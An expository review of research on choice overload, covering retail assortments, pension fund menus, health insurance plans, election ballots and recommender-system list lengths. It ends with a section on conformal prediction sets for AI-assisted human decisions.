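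Small losses in each category can also add up to a large loss for the shop. The average order covered 20 categories. Suppose the cut leaves a household without something it needs in one category out of 50. If these gaps are independent, about a third of its orders will lack something, and the household may do the whole week's shopping elsewhere. A study of one category would barely detect the problem.

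Some evidence suggested that removing clutter helps. When the grocer deleted items that a household had never bought, 23 categories gained a larger share of the household's spending, compared with only four when it deleted items the household had bought before.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The equations for whole orders include no term for the season, so some of the decline attributed to the cut may be a general decline in the second half of the year. The customers had also been using the full range for months. Losing a familiar mustard may annoy people who would not have missed it if the shop had always offered a small range, and the data do not cover new customers.

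Sales are also an imperfect guide to whether customers were worse off. A household that orders less may be buying the same food from a competitor, and the grocer's records do not show how satisfied customers were. A shorter list can also save customers effort even if the shop sells less. *The Short- and Long-term Impact of an Assortment Reduction on Category Sales* (Sloot, Fok and Verhoef, 2006) examined customers' perceptions as well as sales to former and new buyers after an assortment cut at a Dutch retailer.

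### Pensions

An American 401(k) plan is a workplace pension in which employees decide how much of their pay to save and how to divide those savings among the funds on their employer's menu. Iyengar, writing for the pension company TIAA (2017), pointed out that these menus could now be much longer, since the number of mutual funds rose from 98 in 1950 to 8,155 in 2000. The number of companies on the New York Stock Exchange rose only from 1,057 to 2,682 over the same period.

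Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (*How Much Choice is Too Much?*, 2003) studied whether a long list of funds discourages employees from joining a retirement plan. They used 2001 records from the investment company Vanguard, covering 793,794 employees in 647 plans that offered between two and 59 funds. About 71% of the employees contributed. The researchers adjusted for each employee's pay, age, sex, length of service and neighbourhood wealth, and for plan features such as size, loans and matching contributions.

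Participation was about two percentage points lower for every ten additional funds (95% range roughly 0.4 to 3.6), or 20 fewer people saving in a firm with 1,000 employees. According to the same regression, an employer would have to raise its matching rate for contributions by about 11 percentage points to offset this. The effect size is only about 0.04 on the scale used for the experiments, a tenth of the figure for everyone who passed the Californian jam table. But an employee who doesn't join may lose her employer's contribution every year.

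Employers choose the menus, so something other than the number of funds may have kept people out. For example, a firm that leaves its pension to an outside adviser might end up with a long menu and also explain the plan badly. The researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. They also didn't know which employees had read the menu, and its length could not have put off those who hadn't. Following the same firms as they added funds would remove the effect of lasting differences between firms, but not the effect of other changes the firms made at the same time.

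Iyengar and Kamenica used the same company's records to study what people choose once they have joined. Among 580,855 savers in 638 plans, every ten additional funds was associated with a fall of 3.28 percentage points in the proportion of contributions going into funds containing shares, and a rise of 2.87 points in the probability that someone held no shares at all.

Sheena Iyengar and Emir Kamenica think that people facing a long menu look for something simple. To test this, they had passers-by at Columbia University choose from three or 11 gambles, one of which paid $5 whatever happened. Of those with three options, 16% took the sure $5, compared with 63% of those with 11. The three were a subset of the 11, so this violates the regularity axiom, under which adding options to a menu cannot raise the share of people who choose an existing one.

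The sure $5 was also the safest option, so in another experiment Iyengar and Kamenica made the simplest gamble the riskiest. It paid $10 on three faces of a die and nothing on the other three, while every other gamble had a separate payout for each face. Again, 16% of participants chose the simple gamble when there were three options, and 57% chose it when there were 11. Simplicity therefore seems to matter more than safety.

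Choosing the simple option is not always a mistake. In the experiment with the sure $5, people who chose it gave up some money on average, since one of the alternatives paid either $4.50 or $7.75. In the experiment with the die, the simple gamble paid slightly more on average than the complicated ones. The pension records show a shift towards bonds and cash, but the researchers could not tell whether it was a mistake because they could not see what else people owned. A saver who owns shares outside her pension, for example, might sensibly keep her pension in bonds.

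Firms with long menus may also employ more cautious people. Iyengar and Kamenica argue against this because the measurable features associated with long menus are usually also associated with more investment in shares, so adjusting for them makes the effect larger. Unmeasured features could still work in the other direction. Iyengar and Kamenica also suggest that savers might reason like Kamenica's tourist in the jam shop. If employers with short menus list only the best funds, someone who understands little about shares has more reason to avoid shares when the menu is long.

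Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, studied more than half a million savers and found that people typically used three or four funds, whether their plan offered four or 59. This looks more like people ignoring most of a long menu than being overwhelmed by it, although the study includes only those who joined a plan. *401(k) Investment Options, Portfolio Choice and Retirement Wealth* traces changes in investment to the kinds of funds that employers added. Most were actively managed share funds, and they drew money partly from cheaper index funds. On this account, the longer menus harmed savers by offering them more expensive funds.

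That makes it hard to interpret what happens when an employer shortens a menu. Donald Keim and Olivia Mitchell, in *Simplifying Choices in Defined Contribution Retirement Plan* (2017), compared employees' investments before and after such a change. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the concern was that too many options discourage people from researching them, so they end up in funds with high fees. But when an employer removes an expensive fund, everyone who held it has to move their money, even if they do no more research than before, so lower fees would not show that anyone had chosen more carefully.

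### Health insurance

Abaluck and Gruber (2022), in *When Less is More*, separated these two explanations with data from school employees in Oregon. A state board negotiated prices for a list of health plans, and each of roughly 240 school districts chose which of them to offer its staff. Districts therefore could not change the prices by offering more or fewer plans. The researchers compared only the largest insurer's plans, which had nearly identical networks of doctors and so differed little except in their financial terms.

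In 92,133 yearly choices, households picked the cheapest plan available to them less than half the time. A plan's cost included the household's share of the premiums and the medical bills it would have had to cover. On average, households could have saved a little over $500 a year, about a fifth of what they were paying, and one in ten could have saved more than $2,000.

Most people kept their old plan if they could. Of those who switched, 71% moved one or two places along the insurer's list to a similar plan with a lower premium. If all the switchers had minimised their costs, 59% would have made such a move. Abaluck and Gruber call this habit "approximate inertia", and it hardly depended on how much money the move would save.

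In a 2016 working paper, *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets*, Abaluck and Gruber reported a randomised trial that offered the Oregon employees better information through decision-support software. The software had little effect on their choices, largely because they avoided its recommendations.

Shorter menus were associated with lower costs. The next table shows how costs changed as the number of plans rose above two, after adjusting for lasting differences between districts and for employees' medical spending. The last column follows from the other two, because what people paid equals the cost of the cheapest plan plus what they overpaid.

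| Plans on the menu | Overpayment | Total paid | Cost of the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +$264 | +$105 | −$159 |
| 4 | +$408 | +$128 | −$280 |
| 5 | +$437 | +$302 | −$135 |
| 6 | +$567 | +$224 | −$343 |
| 7 | +$742 | +$450 | −$292 |

The best of seven plans cost $292 less than the best of two, yet people offered seven paid $450 more. This is stronger evidence of harm than most laboratory experiments on insurance provide, because it compares what people paid, not only how often they found the best plan.

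Until 2012, no district could offer more than four of the state's plans. When the board lifted the limit, the average menu grew from 3.5 plans to 5.4, which Abaluck and Gruber estimate cost each household $157 a year. All the figures for menus of five or more plans therefore come from a single year. Districts also chose whether to expand their menus. Abaluck and Gruber found little difference in staff or medical spending between districts that offered every plan and those that did not, but a district with a less careful benefits manager might have both offered more plans and given worse advice.

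### Curation or better choosing

Under the broad definition, the extra plans in Oregon caused choice overload, because adding them cost people money. Abaluck and Gruber use the term more narrowly, to mean that people choose by a worse method when they have more options. To test for this, they estimated how people offered each number of plans weighed premiums, expected medical bills, other plan features and the plan they already had. They then applied each set of weights to the same collection of menus.

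A change in how people chose cannot account for the $450, because the methods people used with short and long menus would lead to similar costs. Choosing as people did with two plans would cost an average of $2,785, compared with $2,790 for choosing as they did with seven. The lowest average, $2,713, came from choosing as people did with five.

The cause was which plans were on the menu. A plan that cost $1,000 more on average was ten percentage points less likely to appear on a district's menu. Managers who offered short menus had mostly left out the expensive plans, whose high premiums bought extra cover worth little to their staff. Managers who offered long menus included those plans, and some employees chose them. In their earlier work on Medicare drug plans, Abaluck and Gruber had found that removing plans at random would not make people better off.

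People in the test still weighed costs differently when choosing from small and large menus. With two plans, they gave a dollar of expected medical bills about as much weight as a dollar of premiums, as they should, but with seven they gave it less than a third as much. Other mistakes, such as sticking with an old plan, did not grow steadily with the menu, and the net effect on costs was close to zero. The largest menu had only seven plans, so people may still choose worse from the 40 or more drug plans that many Medicare members have faced.

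Narrowing the menu saved the most when managers knew the people they were choosing for. Abaluck and Gruber simulated removing two plans from every menu. Removing the two with the highest average cost statewide would save each household $75 a year. Removing the two worst in each district would save $245, because a plan that suits one district's staff can be a poor deal in another. Managers working under the four-plan limit had saved people about $150, so they did fairly well without the researchers' data.

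Giving people information would save less than removing bad plans, mainly because people tend to keep the plan they have. In the researchers' simulation, advice good enough to save new employees $329 a year would save existing employees only $192. The most effective real programme they knew of, which gave information to insurance brokers, had saved new customers about $120. Removing a bad plan works even for people who ignore advice, because they can no longer keep that plan.

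In these simulations a single plan was often best, and the ideal number averaged 1.4. This result does not necessarily apply to every insurance market. The Oregon plans shared a network of doctors, so people who lost a plan could keep their doctors. The study also held prices fixed, but insurers might change them if there were fewer plans. Where no manager chooses which plans to offer, as on the public exchanges set up under the Affordable Care Act, limiting the number of plans would not necessarily remove the bad ones.

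Another study of American employees suggests that menu length is not the main problem. *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?* examined a firm whose menu included dominated plans, which could never be the better deal. Many employees chose these plans, disproportionately those with low incomes. In online experiments modelled on that menu, its complexity explained a modest part of the mistakes. Poor understanding of insurance explained much more, and it can lead people to choose badly even between two plans.

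### Elections

Nobody curates the candidates in an open election, and voters cannot easily compare them by price. Haruhara (2026), in *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior*, looked for a sign of poor choices that can be detected without knowing which candidate is best. In Tokyo's municipal elections, every household receives a pamphlet in which candidates describe their careers and policies, and a lottery decides which page each candidate appears on. If candidates on the front page win more often, some votes must depend on the lottery.

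The data cover 8,450 candidates in 165 elections between 1987 and 2023, each with 25 to 82 candidates. Three-quarters of the candidates won a seat. A place on the front page raised a candidate's chance of winning by about four percentage points.

Haruhara tested whether this advantage grows with the number of candidates. An exciting contest might both attract more candidates and make voters read more carefully, so simply comparing elections with many candidates to those with few could hide the effect. He therefore used the front-door criterion, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that traces a cause's effect through an intermediate step. Here the step is the length of the pamphlet, which depends only on the number of candidates and each municipality's fixed rules.

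In Ota City, for example, 48 candidates fill four pages, but a 49th makes the pamphlet six pages long. Two elections with almost the same number of candidates can therefore have pamphlets of different lengths. Haruhara estimated how many pages each extra candidate adds and how each extra page changes the chance of winning, then multiplied the two estimates.

| | Front page | Inner pages |
|---|---|---|
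| Pages added by each extra candidate | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| Change in chance of winning per extra page | +1.47 points | −1.33 points |
| Change in chance of winning per extra candidate | +0.15 points | −0.17 points |

Each extra candidate increases the front page's advantage by 0.32 percentage points (95% range 0.05 to 0.59), or 8% of its average size. If the relationship is a straight line, ten more candidates would raise the advantage from about four points to about seven. Haruhara found no reliable change in the back page's advantage.

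The estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the number of candidates has a straight-line effect of its own. Within one municipality, the number of candidates determines the length of the pamphlet, so the method can separate their effects only by using jumps in the page count. If the candidates' own effect is curved, the estimated effect of pages could include part of it. The estimate also leaves out any other influence the number of candidates has, such as through more posters and street speeches.

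Haruhara concludes that voters simplify their decisions when there are more candidates. The result fits that explanation, but it would also appear if voters read the same way regardless of the number of candidates. Suppose that everyone reads the front page and one other page picked at random. A third of voters would read each of the other pages in a four-page pamphlet, but only a fifth would in a six-page pamphlet. The front page's advantage would grow even though everyone still reads two pages.

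On either explanation, the lottery decides more seats when pamphlets are longer. Haruhara also infers that voters' choices move further from their true preferences, but he does not measure those preferences. An extra candidate may be the one some voters wanted. And if the lottery mostly affects choices between candidates whom a voter likes equally, she loses little.

The evidence is even less clear on whether crowded elections discourage people from voting. Of the studies Haruhara reviews, one found that more candidates led to more deliberately spoiled ballots, while three found that more candidates raised turnout. Others found that the effect depends on the electoral system, or that turnout rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. A new candidate can bring out supporters who would otherwise stay home.

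### Surveys

People who worry about choice overload tend to live in places with a lot of choice. In *Choice Deprivation, Choice Overload, and Satisfaction with Choices Across Six Nations*, Reutskaja and colleagues (2022) asked about both too much choice and too little, and found that having too little predicted dissatisfaction more strongly. This is a useful corrective to experiments that don't test having too little choice, such as those in which even the smaller set contains six kinds of luxury chocolate.

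Adding options would not necessarily make these people happier. Someone whose town has one bad clinic may say that she has too little choice, but a second bad clinic would not satisfy her. Dissatisfaction can also cause the feeling of having too little choice, if people who dislike what they ended up with conclude that the range must have been too small. The feeling also depends on whether the options suit the person, not only on how many there are. A man with very large feet can feel that he has too little choice in a shop with 200 pairs of shoes if none of them fit.

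Income is another possible cause. People with little money can afford fewer options, and they have other reasons to be dissatisfied. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the number of options for only some people, as the online grocer did when it cut its range.

*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) surveyed students looking for jobs. It compared maximizers, who look for the best option, with satisficers, who settle for one that is good enough. The maximizers got better-paid jobs but were less satisfied with them.

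Schwartz would explain this by regret and high expectations, but the effort of searching could produce a similar pattern without any regret. In the earlier example with 24 options worth between 0 and 1, each inspection reduces the net value by 0.01. A maximizer who inspects everything gets an option worth 0.96 on average. A satisficer who takes the first option worth at least 0.859 gets one worth about 0.93 after roughly seven inspections. After subtracting for inspections, the maximizer has 0.72 left and the satisficer 0.86, so the maximizer is worse off despite finding a better option.

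The survey does not show that maximizing caused either the higher pay or the lower satisfaction. Ambitious students may be more likely both to maximize and to enter well-paid professions, and gloomy students might report less satisfaction with any job. The better-paid jobs may also have had longer hours or worse bosses. If so, the maximizers were right to be less satisfied and had not clearly made better decisions. Since the researchers did not vary the number of jobs on offer, the survey also does not show whether a shorter list of vacancies would have helped the maximizers or just cost them some of the extra pay.

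## How many items a recommender system should show

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks options for a person, usually based on past behaviour. Film services, online shops and digital libraries use one because they hold too many items for anyone to look through. Someone must also decide how many of the selected items to show. Findings from experiments with jams and chocolates may not apply to this decision, because every item on a recommended list was selected for its appeal.

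### Lists of near-equals

Suppose a service has 1,000 films, and each film's value to a particular viewer is a random number between 0 and 1. Five films picked at random would be worth about 0.83, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 on average. If the service instead recommended the five best of the 1,000, they would all be worth more than 0.99 on average. The average difference in value between the best and second-best films would be about 0.17 in the random list and 0.001 in the recommended list.

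This makes the choice harder but less important. A viewer who picks blindly from the random list loses 0.33 compared with picking the best film on it. She loses only 0.002 by picking blindly from the five best films, and about 0.01 from the 20 best. She loses far more if she can't decide and watches nothing.

A film recommender shows a list instead of a single film because its predictions contain errors and can't account for a viewer being tired tonight and wanting a comedy. The films on the list have similar predicted values, but their true values to her may differ widely. A longer list is useful to the extent that she can see differences that the predictions don't capture.

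In *Product set granularity and consumer response to recommendations*, Tsekouras, Dellaert and colleagues (2019) tested whether close values put people off. They analysed 9,330 visits to a Dutch website that recommended mortgages. Visitors entered the kind of mortgage they wanted, and the site listed the matches, lowest interest rate first. On average they opened the details of 1.17 mortgages, and on 27.2% of visits they asked for a quote.

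Visitors were less likely to ask for a quote when the interest rates of the first nine mortgages were closer together, even after the researchers adjusted for the best rate. Suppose the rates on one list run from 4.00% to 4.45%, and on another from 4.00% to 4.18%. If 27% of visitors who see the first list ask for a quote, the regression implies that about 23% of those who see the second will (95% range 20% to 26%). The best rate on the second list would have to be about 0.4 percentage points lower to bring that share up to 27%.

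Yet the second list is safer to choose from. The average visitor wanted to borrow about 223,000 euros. If the rates are evenly spaced, someone who picks at random pays about 300 euros less interest a year with the second list than with the first. The website earned a fee for each quote, so it stood to gain from the first list, where most of the mortgages were worse.

These lists were not randomly assigned. Tsekouras and colleagues separated out the variation that came from what visitors had entered and used the variation that came from changes in the market. Those changes could affect borrowers in other ways. For example, if all the banks were cutting their rates in the same week, the rates might move closer together while borrowers waited for further cuts.

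The researchers think visitors who see mortgages with similar rates spend their time comparing the list and don't get as far as reading about any one mortgage. These visitors did spend a smaller share of their time on the detailed pages, but adjusting for that share shrank the estimated effect by only about a quarter. Someone who has already decided to request a quote also has a reason to read the details first, so the time spent reading may be partly a result of the decision.

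In a controlled online experiment that supports the main finding, Tsekouras and colleagues showed 399 people ten recommended cameras and let them buy one or postpone the decision. The cameras were either close in attractiveness or further apart. Among the 58% of people who were experienced with cameras and interested in them, seeing cameras that were close in attractiveness cut the odds of buying by more than half.

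They also argue that people who are less engaged in a decision are less bothered when options are close in value. The mortgage data show no sign of this. The coefficient was −7.53 for visitors who had skipped some of the questions about themselves and −7.15 for those who had answered them all. Only the second was statistically significant, but that is because far more visitors were in that group.

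### Short, long and varied film lists

Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems*, compared lists of five and 20 films. The software chose the films for each participant from MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings. Participants found the list of 20 good films more attractive than the list of five but harder to choose from, and they were no more satisfied with the film they picked. With the longer list, they also looked up more information and took longer over it.

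Bollen and colleagues explain the result as two effects that cancel out. The appeal of a long list raises satisfaction, while the difficulty of choosing from it lowers satisfaction. This explanation relies on correlations between people's answers to different questions, which are weaker evidence than the findings on list length itself, because a person who dislikes her film may remember the choice as difficult. By the measures used in earlier experiments, the longer list did not reduce satisfaction, but it required more effort and had no measurable benefit.

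A service could make the choice easier by adding worse films so that the good ones stand out, much as the wider spread of interest rates did on the mortgage site. It could also offer films that are equally good but more varied, which Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2011) tried in *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists*.

Their method depends on how the software predicts ratings. The software uses many past ratings to work out each film's score on a few hidden features and each user's weight on the same features. To predict a user's rating of a film, it multiplies the film's score on each feature by the user's weight on that feature, then adds the results. Suppose there are four films and a viewer with a weight of 0.5 on each of two features.

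| Film | First feature | Second feature | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The software expects her to like all four films equally, but C and D are nearly the same sort of film, while A and B are quite different. The researchers could make a list more varied without lowering its predicted quality by picking films that lie far apart on the hidden features. People found the more varied lists more attractive and less difficult to choose from.

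In *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction*, Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg (2016) compared varied film lists with the usual lists, which contain the films with the highest predicted ratings. Short varied lists left people just as satisfied and took less effort to choose from. The researchers concluded that, at least for films, such lists might be the best a service can offer.

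The result is a little surprising, because Gourville and Soman found that people put off choosing when each option has something the others lack. A viewer choosing between two different films has to give up more than one choosing between two near-copies. Films may be an exception because she can watch the other one tomorrow, so she gives up little. It may also be easier to notice which sort of film she is in the mood for than to find a reason to prefer one of two near-copies.

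Variety also protects the viewer against the software's mistakes. Suppose each film on a list has a 30% chance of suiting her tonight. If the films are so alike that either all or none would suit her, five films give her the same 30% chance of finding a suitable one as a single film does. If they differ enough that the chances are independent, two films give her a 51% chance and five give her 83%. A varied list of two is therefore more likely to include a suitable film than a uniform list of any length. In this case, shortening the list can improve the decision itself, provided that the near-copies are removed.

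Rearranging a long list seems to achieve less. In *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces*, 150 people chose recipes from a single list, a grid or several separate lists. They found the grid and the separate lists easier to use, but the layout made no difference to how difficult they found the choice or how satisfied they were with it. Earlier work had found such differences, and the explanations shown with the recipes may not have been helpful enough to produce them here. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

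### Why clicks per item fall while total clicks rise

Some digital libraries recommend related articles next to the one a reader has opened. In *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries*, Beierle, Aizawa and Beel looked at 63 libraries and reference managers and found that 19 did this. Most of the 19 showed three, four or five articles, and none showed more than ten. The researchers could find no published reason for these numbers.

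They then varied the number of recommendations at Sowiport, a German library for the social sciences. Each time a reader opened an article's page, the software showed a random number of recommendations, from one to 15. Their data cover 3.4 million recommended items.

| Items on the list | Clicks per 1,000 lists | Click rate per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 0.84% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.33% |
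| 5 | 12.6 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 16.0 | 0.16% |
| 15 | 21.4 | 0.14% |

The two columns of results lead to opposite recommendations. A librarian who wants the highest click rate per item should show one article, and one who wants the most clicks should show at least 15. Both columns describe the same behaviour. If C(n) is the number of clicks on 1,000 lists of n items, the average number of clicks per item position is C(n)/n. Adding an item lowers this average whenever

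C(n + 1) − C(n) < C(n) / n

that is, whenever the new item brings in fewer clicks than the existing ones did on average. At Sowiport, a second item brought in 1.4 more clicks per 1,000 lists, compared with 8.4 for a single item. The total went up, and the rate per item fell by almost half.

The click rate per item would fall as lists got longer even if readers had unlimited patience, so the drop doesn't establish that readers quickly feel overloaded, which Beierle and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. A reader who wants exactly one more article, and always finds the best match, clicks once whether the list has three items or 15. Her click rate per item is 33% with the shorter list and 7% with the longer one, though the longer list does her no harm.

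Total clicks per list rose all the way to 15 items, so there was no overload in the sense of more options producing fewer clicks. Chance can't explain the rise. If every length came up equally often, there were about 28,000 lists of each length, and the 95% range is roughly 7 to 10 clicks per 1,000 lists with one item and 20 to 23 with 15. The smaller increases in between are less certain.

A rising total of clicks does not show that readers were better off either. For each list, the software randomly picked one of four recommendation methods, one of which chose articles at random, so many of the items were probably of little interest. A reader may have clicked on a second article because the first was useless. Beierle and colleagues also point out that the same recommendations could appear on page after page, and that each click opened a new tab, so readers may have forgotten the list they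 came from. The total also doesn't show how many readers clicked on anything.

The web search studies that Beierle and colleagues review are similarly mixed. In an experiment by Kelly and Azzopardi with three, six or ten results per page, people who saw ten viewed and saved the most documents. Oulasvirta and colleagues gave 24 people either six or 24 results and reported a "paradox of choice", with lower satisfaction with the longer list. Google users said they wanted more results per page, but traffic dropped when Google provided them. The company suspected the extra loading time, which would not be an effect of choice overload.

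### The Alibaba experiment

Counting purchases avoids some of these problems, because a shopper usually wants one camera, while a reader can use several articles. In *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, more than a hundred times as many people as Scheibehenne's and Chernev's teams pooled combined.

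UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes a two-month experiment in 2020 on Taobao and Tmall, two of Alibaba's marketplaces. When a customer asked a seller about a product and did not buy it within five minutes, an automatic message recommended products to them. The researchers varied the number of products from one to four. The first was always the one the customer had asked about, and an algorithm chose the others from similar products.

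Customers were more likely to click, and to buy, when the message contained two products than when it contained one, three or four. This looks like a violation of the regularity axiom outside the laboratory. If the longer messages included the products that a shorter one would have shown, some customers who would have bought from a message with two products bought nothing when shown three or four.

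The rise from one to two makes sense on the standard view. A customer who asks whether a coat comes in wool and then doesn't buy it may have learned that there is no wool version, so she needs a different coat. The fall after two is harder to explain, because each added product must have suited someone and the product the customer had asked about was still at the top.

Long and colleagues attribute as much as 64% of the fall to customers who never clicked on any of the products. In an invented example, 10% of customers click when there are two products and 20% of those who click buy, so 2.00% of customers buy. With four products, 9% click and 19% of those buy, so 1.71% of customers buy. If only the click rate had changed, 1.80% would have bought. The loss of clicks therefore accounts for 0.20 percentage points of the 0.29-point fall, or 69%.

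The rest is harder to interpret because the researchers randomly assigned how many products each customer saw, but customers chose whether to click. Those who clicked on a list of four may have been keener, or less sure of what they wanted, than those who clicked on a list of two. A lower purchase rate among them need not mean that the extra products discouraged them from buying.

A share of the fall also doesn't show how large the fall was. With 1.6 million people, even a tiny fall would be statistically reliable. If the four groups were equal in size and the share of customers who bought something dropped from 2.00% to 1.93%, the difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance. Such a drop could matter to a company of Alibaba's size and still be far too small for a customer to notice or a laboratory experiment to detect.

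### Why customers did not start looking

The clicks fit theories in which people give up before inspecting anything, such as Nocke and Rey's, better than theories in which searching exhausts them. But the fit is only partial, because these customers already knew the first product well enough to have asked about it. They also had a starting point, and the difficulty in Auster and Che's model is lacking one. A customer put off by four unknown coats could have clicked on the familiar one and ignored the rest.

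Auster and Che's model only partly fits this case, though. The difficulty in the model is the lack of a starting point, but these customers had one because they already knew the first product well enough to have asked about it. A customer put off by four unknown coats could have clicked on the familiar one and ignored the rest.

Long and colleagues suggest that customers anticipate regret. UCLA Anderson Review explains that a larger set makes people more worried about choosing wrongly, and that they can reduce the worry only by comparing the options carefully, which may be more work than they are willing to do. This explains lost purchases only if, as Buturak and Evren assume, people expect to regret a bad purchase but not a message they ignored. That assumption is reasonable for an unsolicited message.

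Customers may also have judged the message by the average quality of its contents, as people may have judged the menus in Smith's experiments. If the algorithm put its closest match second, the third and fourth products were worse matches, so a message with four would have looked less relevant. Or a message about four products may look like an advertisement, while a message about one or two looks like a reply to a question. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by choosing the added products at random from a set of equally good matches, and by telling some customers how the seller had selected them.

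The fall was larger for expensive products. Among product categories, it was largest for beauty products, electronics, and food and drink, and smaller for clothing and accessories. Regret would explain the effect of price, since a bad purchase costs more when the product is expensive. The fall may be smaller for clothing because tastes vary so much that each extra item has a better chance of suiting the customer, or because people enjoy looking at clothes. The harm was greater during the working week than at weekends, which suggests that busy people are less willing to start comparing. But the researchers could not randomly assign customers to be busy, and weekday and weekend shoppers may differ in other ways.

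### What a purchase leaves out

The peak at two comes from an unusual situation called retargeting, in which marketers follow up customers who showed interest in a product but didn't buy it. These customers had a particular product in mind, and some had probably decided against it. Someone browsing a shop's website to see what laptops exist has no favourite yet, and might find two laptops far too few. The experiment also stopped at four products, so it can't show whether sales would have kept falling with ten.

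The analysis covers people who viewed the message. The comparison is fair if they couldn't tell how many products the message contained until they opened it. If a preview showed the number, that number could have influenced who opened the message, as the number of jams may have influenced who stopped at the table in California.

A larger limitation is that the experiment recorded only whether customers bought something from the message. Someone who did not may have bought a better product from another seller, or realised that she didn't need one. Among those who did buy, the experiment doesn't show whether people offered two products chose better than people offered four, paid less for the same thing, or were happier with it a month later. It measures deferral very precisely, but not decision quality or satisfaction.

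Another retail experiment shows that sales can be a poor measure of how well customers choose. UNSW BusinessThink's *Finding the sweet spot for online product recommendation sales* describes the experiment, which Kim, Fang and Chintagunta ran with 47,996 customers of an American online shop in late 2019. They varied how much information appeared with each recommended product. Some customers saw only its name, some also saw its price or its reviews, and some saw all three.

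Sales were highest when customers saw either the price or the reviews, but not both. Customers who saw both could quickly tell that a product did not suit them, so they dismissed it and explored less of the site. This was bad for the shop, but it helped customers who would otherwise have spent ten minutes looking at unsuitable products, or bought one. The shop's managers might describe the customers who saw both as overloaded, when some of them were well informed.

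Customers who saw only names had to open a product's page to learn anything about it. They clicked on the most products and stayed longest, but bought less than those who saw one piece of information. Many entries at Sowiport also contained little information, which is another reason to be cautious about the rising number of clicks there.

Recommendation agents can also make decisions easier but leave people more uncertain about them, as Rohden and Espartel (2024) found in three experiments on online grocery shopping, reported in *Consumer reactions to technology in retail*. People may feel less in control of a choice when they haven't narrowed the options themselves. They may also have good reason to be uncertain, because they don't know what the software left out or whose interests it serves.

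### Product lists in a conversation

Alibaba's customers received the products in a message while chatting with a seller, so the experiment is a closer guide to chat-based shopping assistants than most studies of web pages are. A short list in a chat takes up the whole reply, and a customer can't glance past it as she can a strip of pictures at the edge of a page. However, Alibaba's customers had asked about one product and then received others, whereas a customer who asks an assistant for a tent has requested options.

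An assistant can also ask what a customer needs before it recommends anything. If she says she needs a tent for two people and will carry it herself, the assistant can use those requirements to rule out most tents. Curating the list this way should help her more than using a general rule to cut it from ten items to two, but it works only if she knows what she needs and the assistant uses her answer properly.

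To learn how real customers respond to lists of different lengths, a shop has to vary the length at random, as Alibaba did, and it should follow buyers long enough to see what they return. A developer can run thousands of conversations a day with simulated customers, but one who chose a list length with Hesitator, the simulated shopper based on the 2015 meta-analysis, would mostly be reproducing its creators' interpretation of the regression.

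The best number may also differ from one request to the next. Beierle and colleagues suggest showing ten related articles when ten are highly relevant and two when only two are. When a customer will buy only one item, such as a tent or a camera, how confidently the software can predict her choice may be a better guide than relevance. If it predicts with high confidence that one product is best, there is little reason to show nine others that are almost as good. If it can't predict which of several different products she would prefer, a longer list lets her choose using information the software doesn't have. Prediction sets, which are lists built to contain the right answer with a stated probability, also grow longer when predictions are less certain.

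## AI systems that shorten the list for a human decision-maker

A doctor looking at a photograph of a rash could consider hundreds of diagnoses, and software can cut them to three. Unlike the best film to recommend, the right diagnosis does not depend on what the person choosing prefers. A shorter list may make the right diagnosis easier to find, but if the software leaves it out, a doctor who has to choose from the list will be wrong.

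Researchers mostly study lists shortened by AI by asking members of the public to label pictures or text, because these tasks have known answers and need no specialists. The list is usually a prediction set, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the right answer. The standard way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues described in a 2005 book.

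### How conformal prediction builds a list

Suppose a model identifies animals in photographs by giving every possible label a score between 0 and 1, with the scores for each photo adding up to 1. The scores look like probabilities, but models are often overconfident, so a designer who lists the top labels until their scores add up to 0.95 can't count on the list including the right one 95% of the time. Conformal prediction avoids this by checking the scores against photos with known answers. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a common version with four steps.

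1. Collect some calibration photos that the model did not see in training, along with their right labels. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each photo, subtract the model's score for the right label from 1. The result is near 0 if the model did well and near 1 if it was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, take the 95th as the threshold. (With n photos and an allowed error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
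4. For a new photo, list every label for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, this means every label with a score of at least 0.10.

If the model scores a new photo 0.62 for bear, 0.25 for dog and 0.08 for cat, the list contains bear and dog. A clear photo that scores 0.97 for bear produces a list with only bear, and a murky photo with five labels at about 0.15 each produces a list of all five.

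The coverage follows from how the results rank. If the new photo comes from the same source as the other 99, the result for its right label is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which are at or below the threshold, so the right label is on the list. This holds even for a bad model, but such a model gives right labels low scores, which raises the threshold and makes the lists longer.

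### What the guarantee leaves out

Coverage is an average over many cases. Suppose that 90% of a clinic's patients have common rashes and the rest have rare ones. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 99% of the common rashes and 59% of the rare ones, coverage is 95%, but patients with rare rashes are poorly served. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the coverage guarantee as "personalized".

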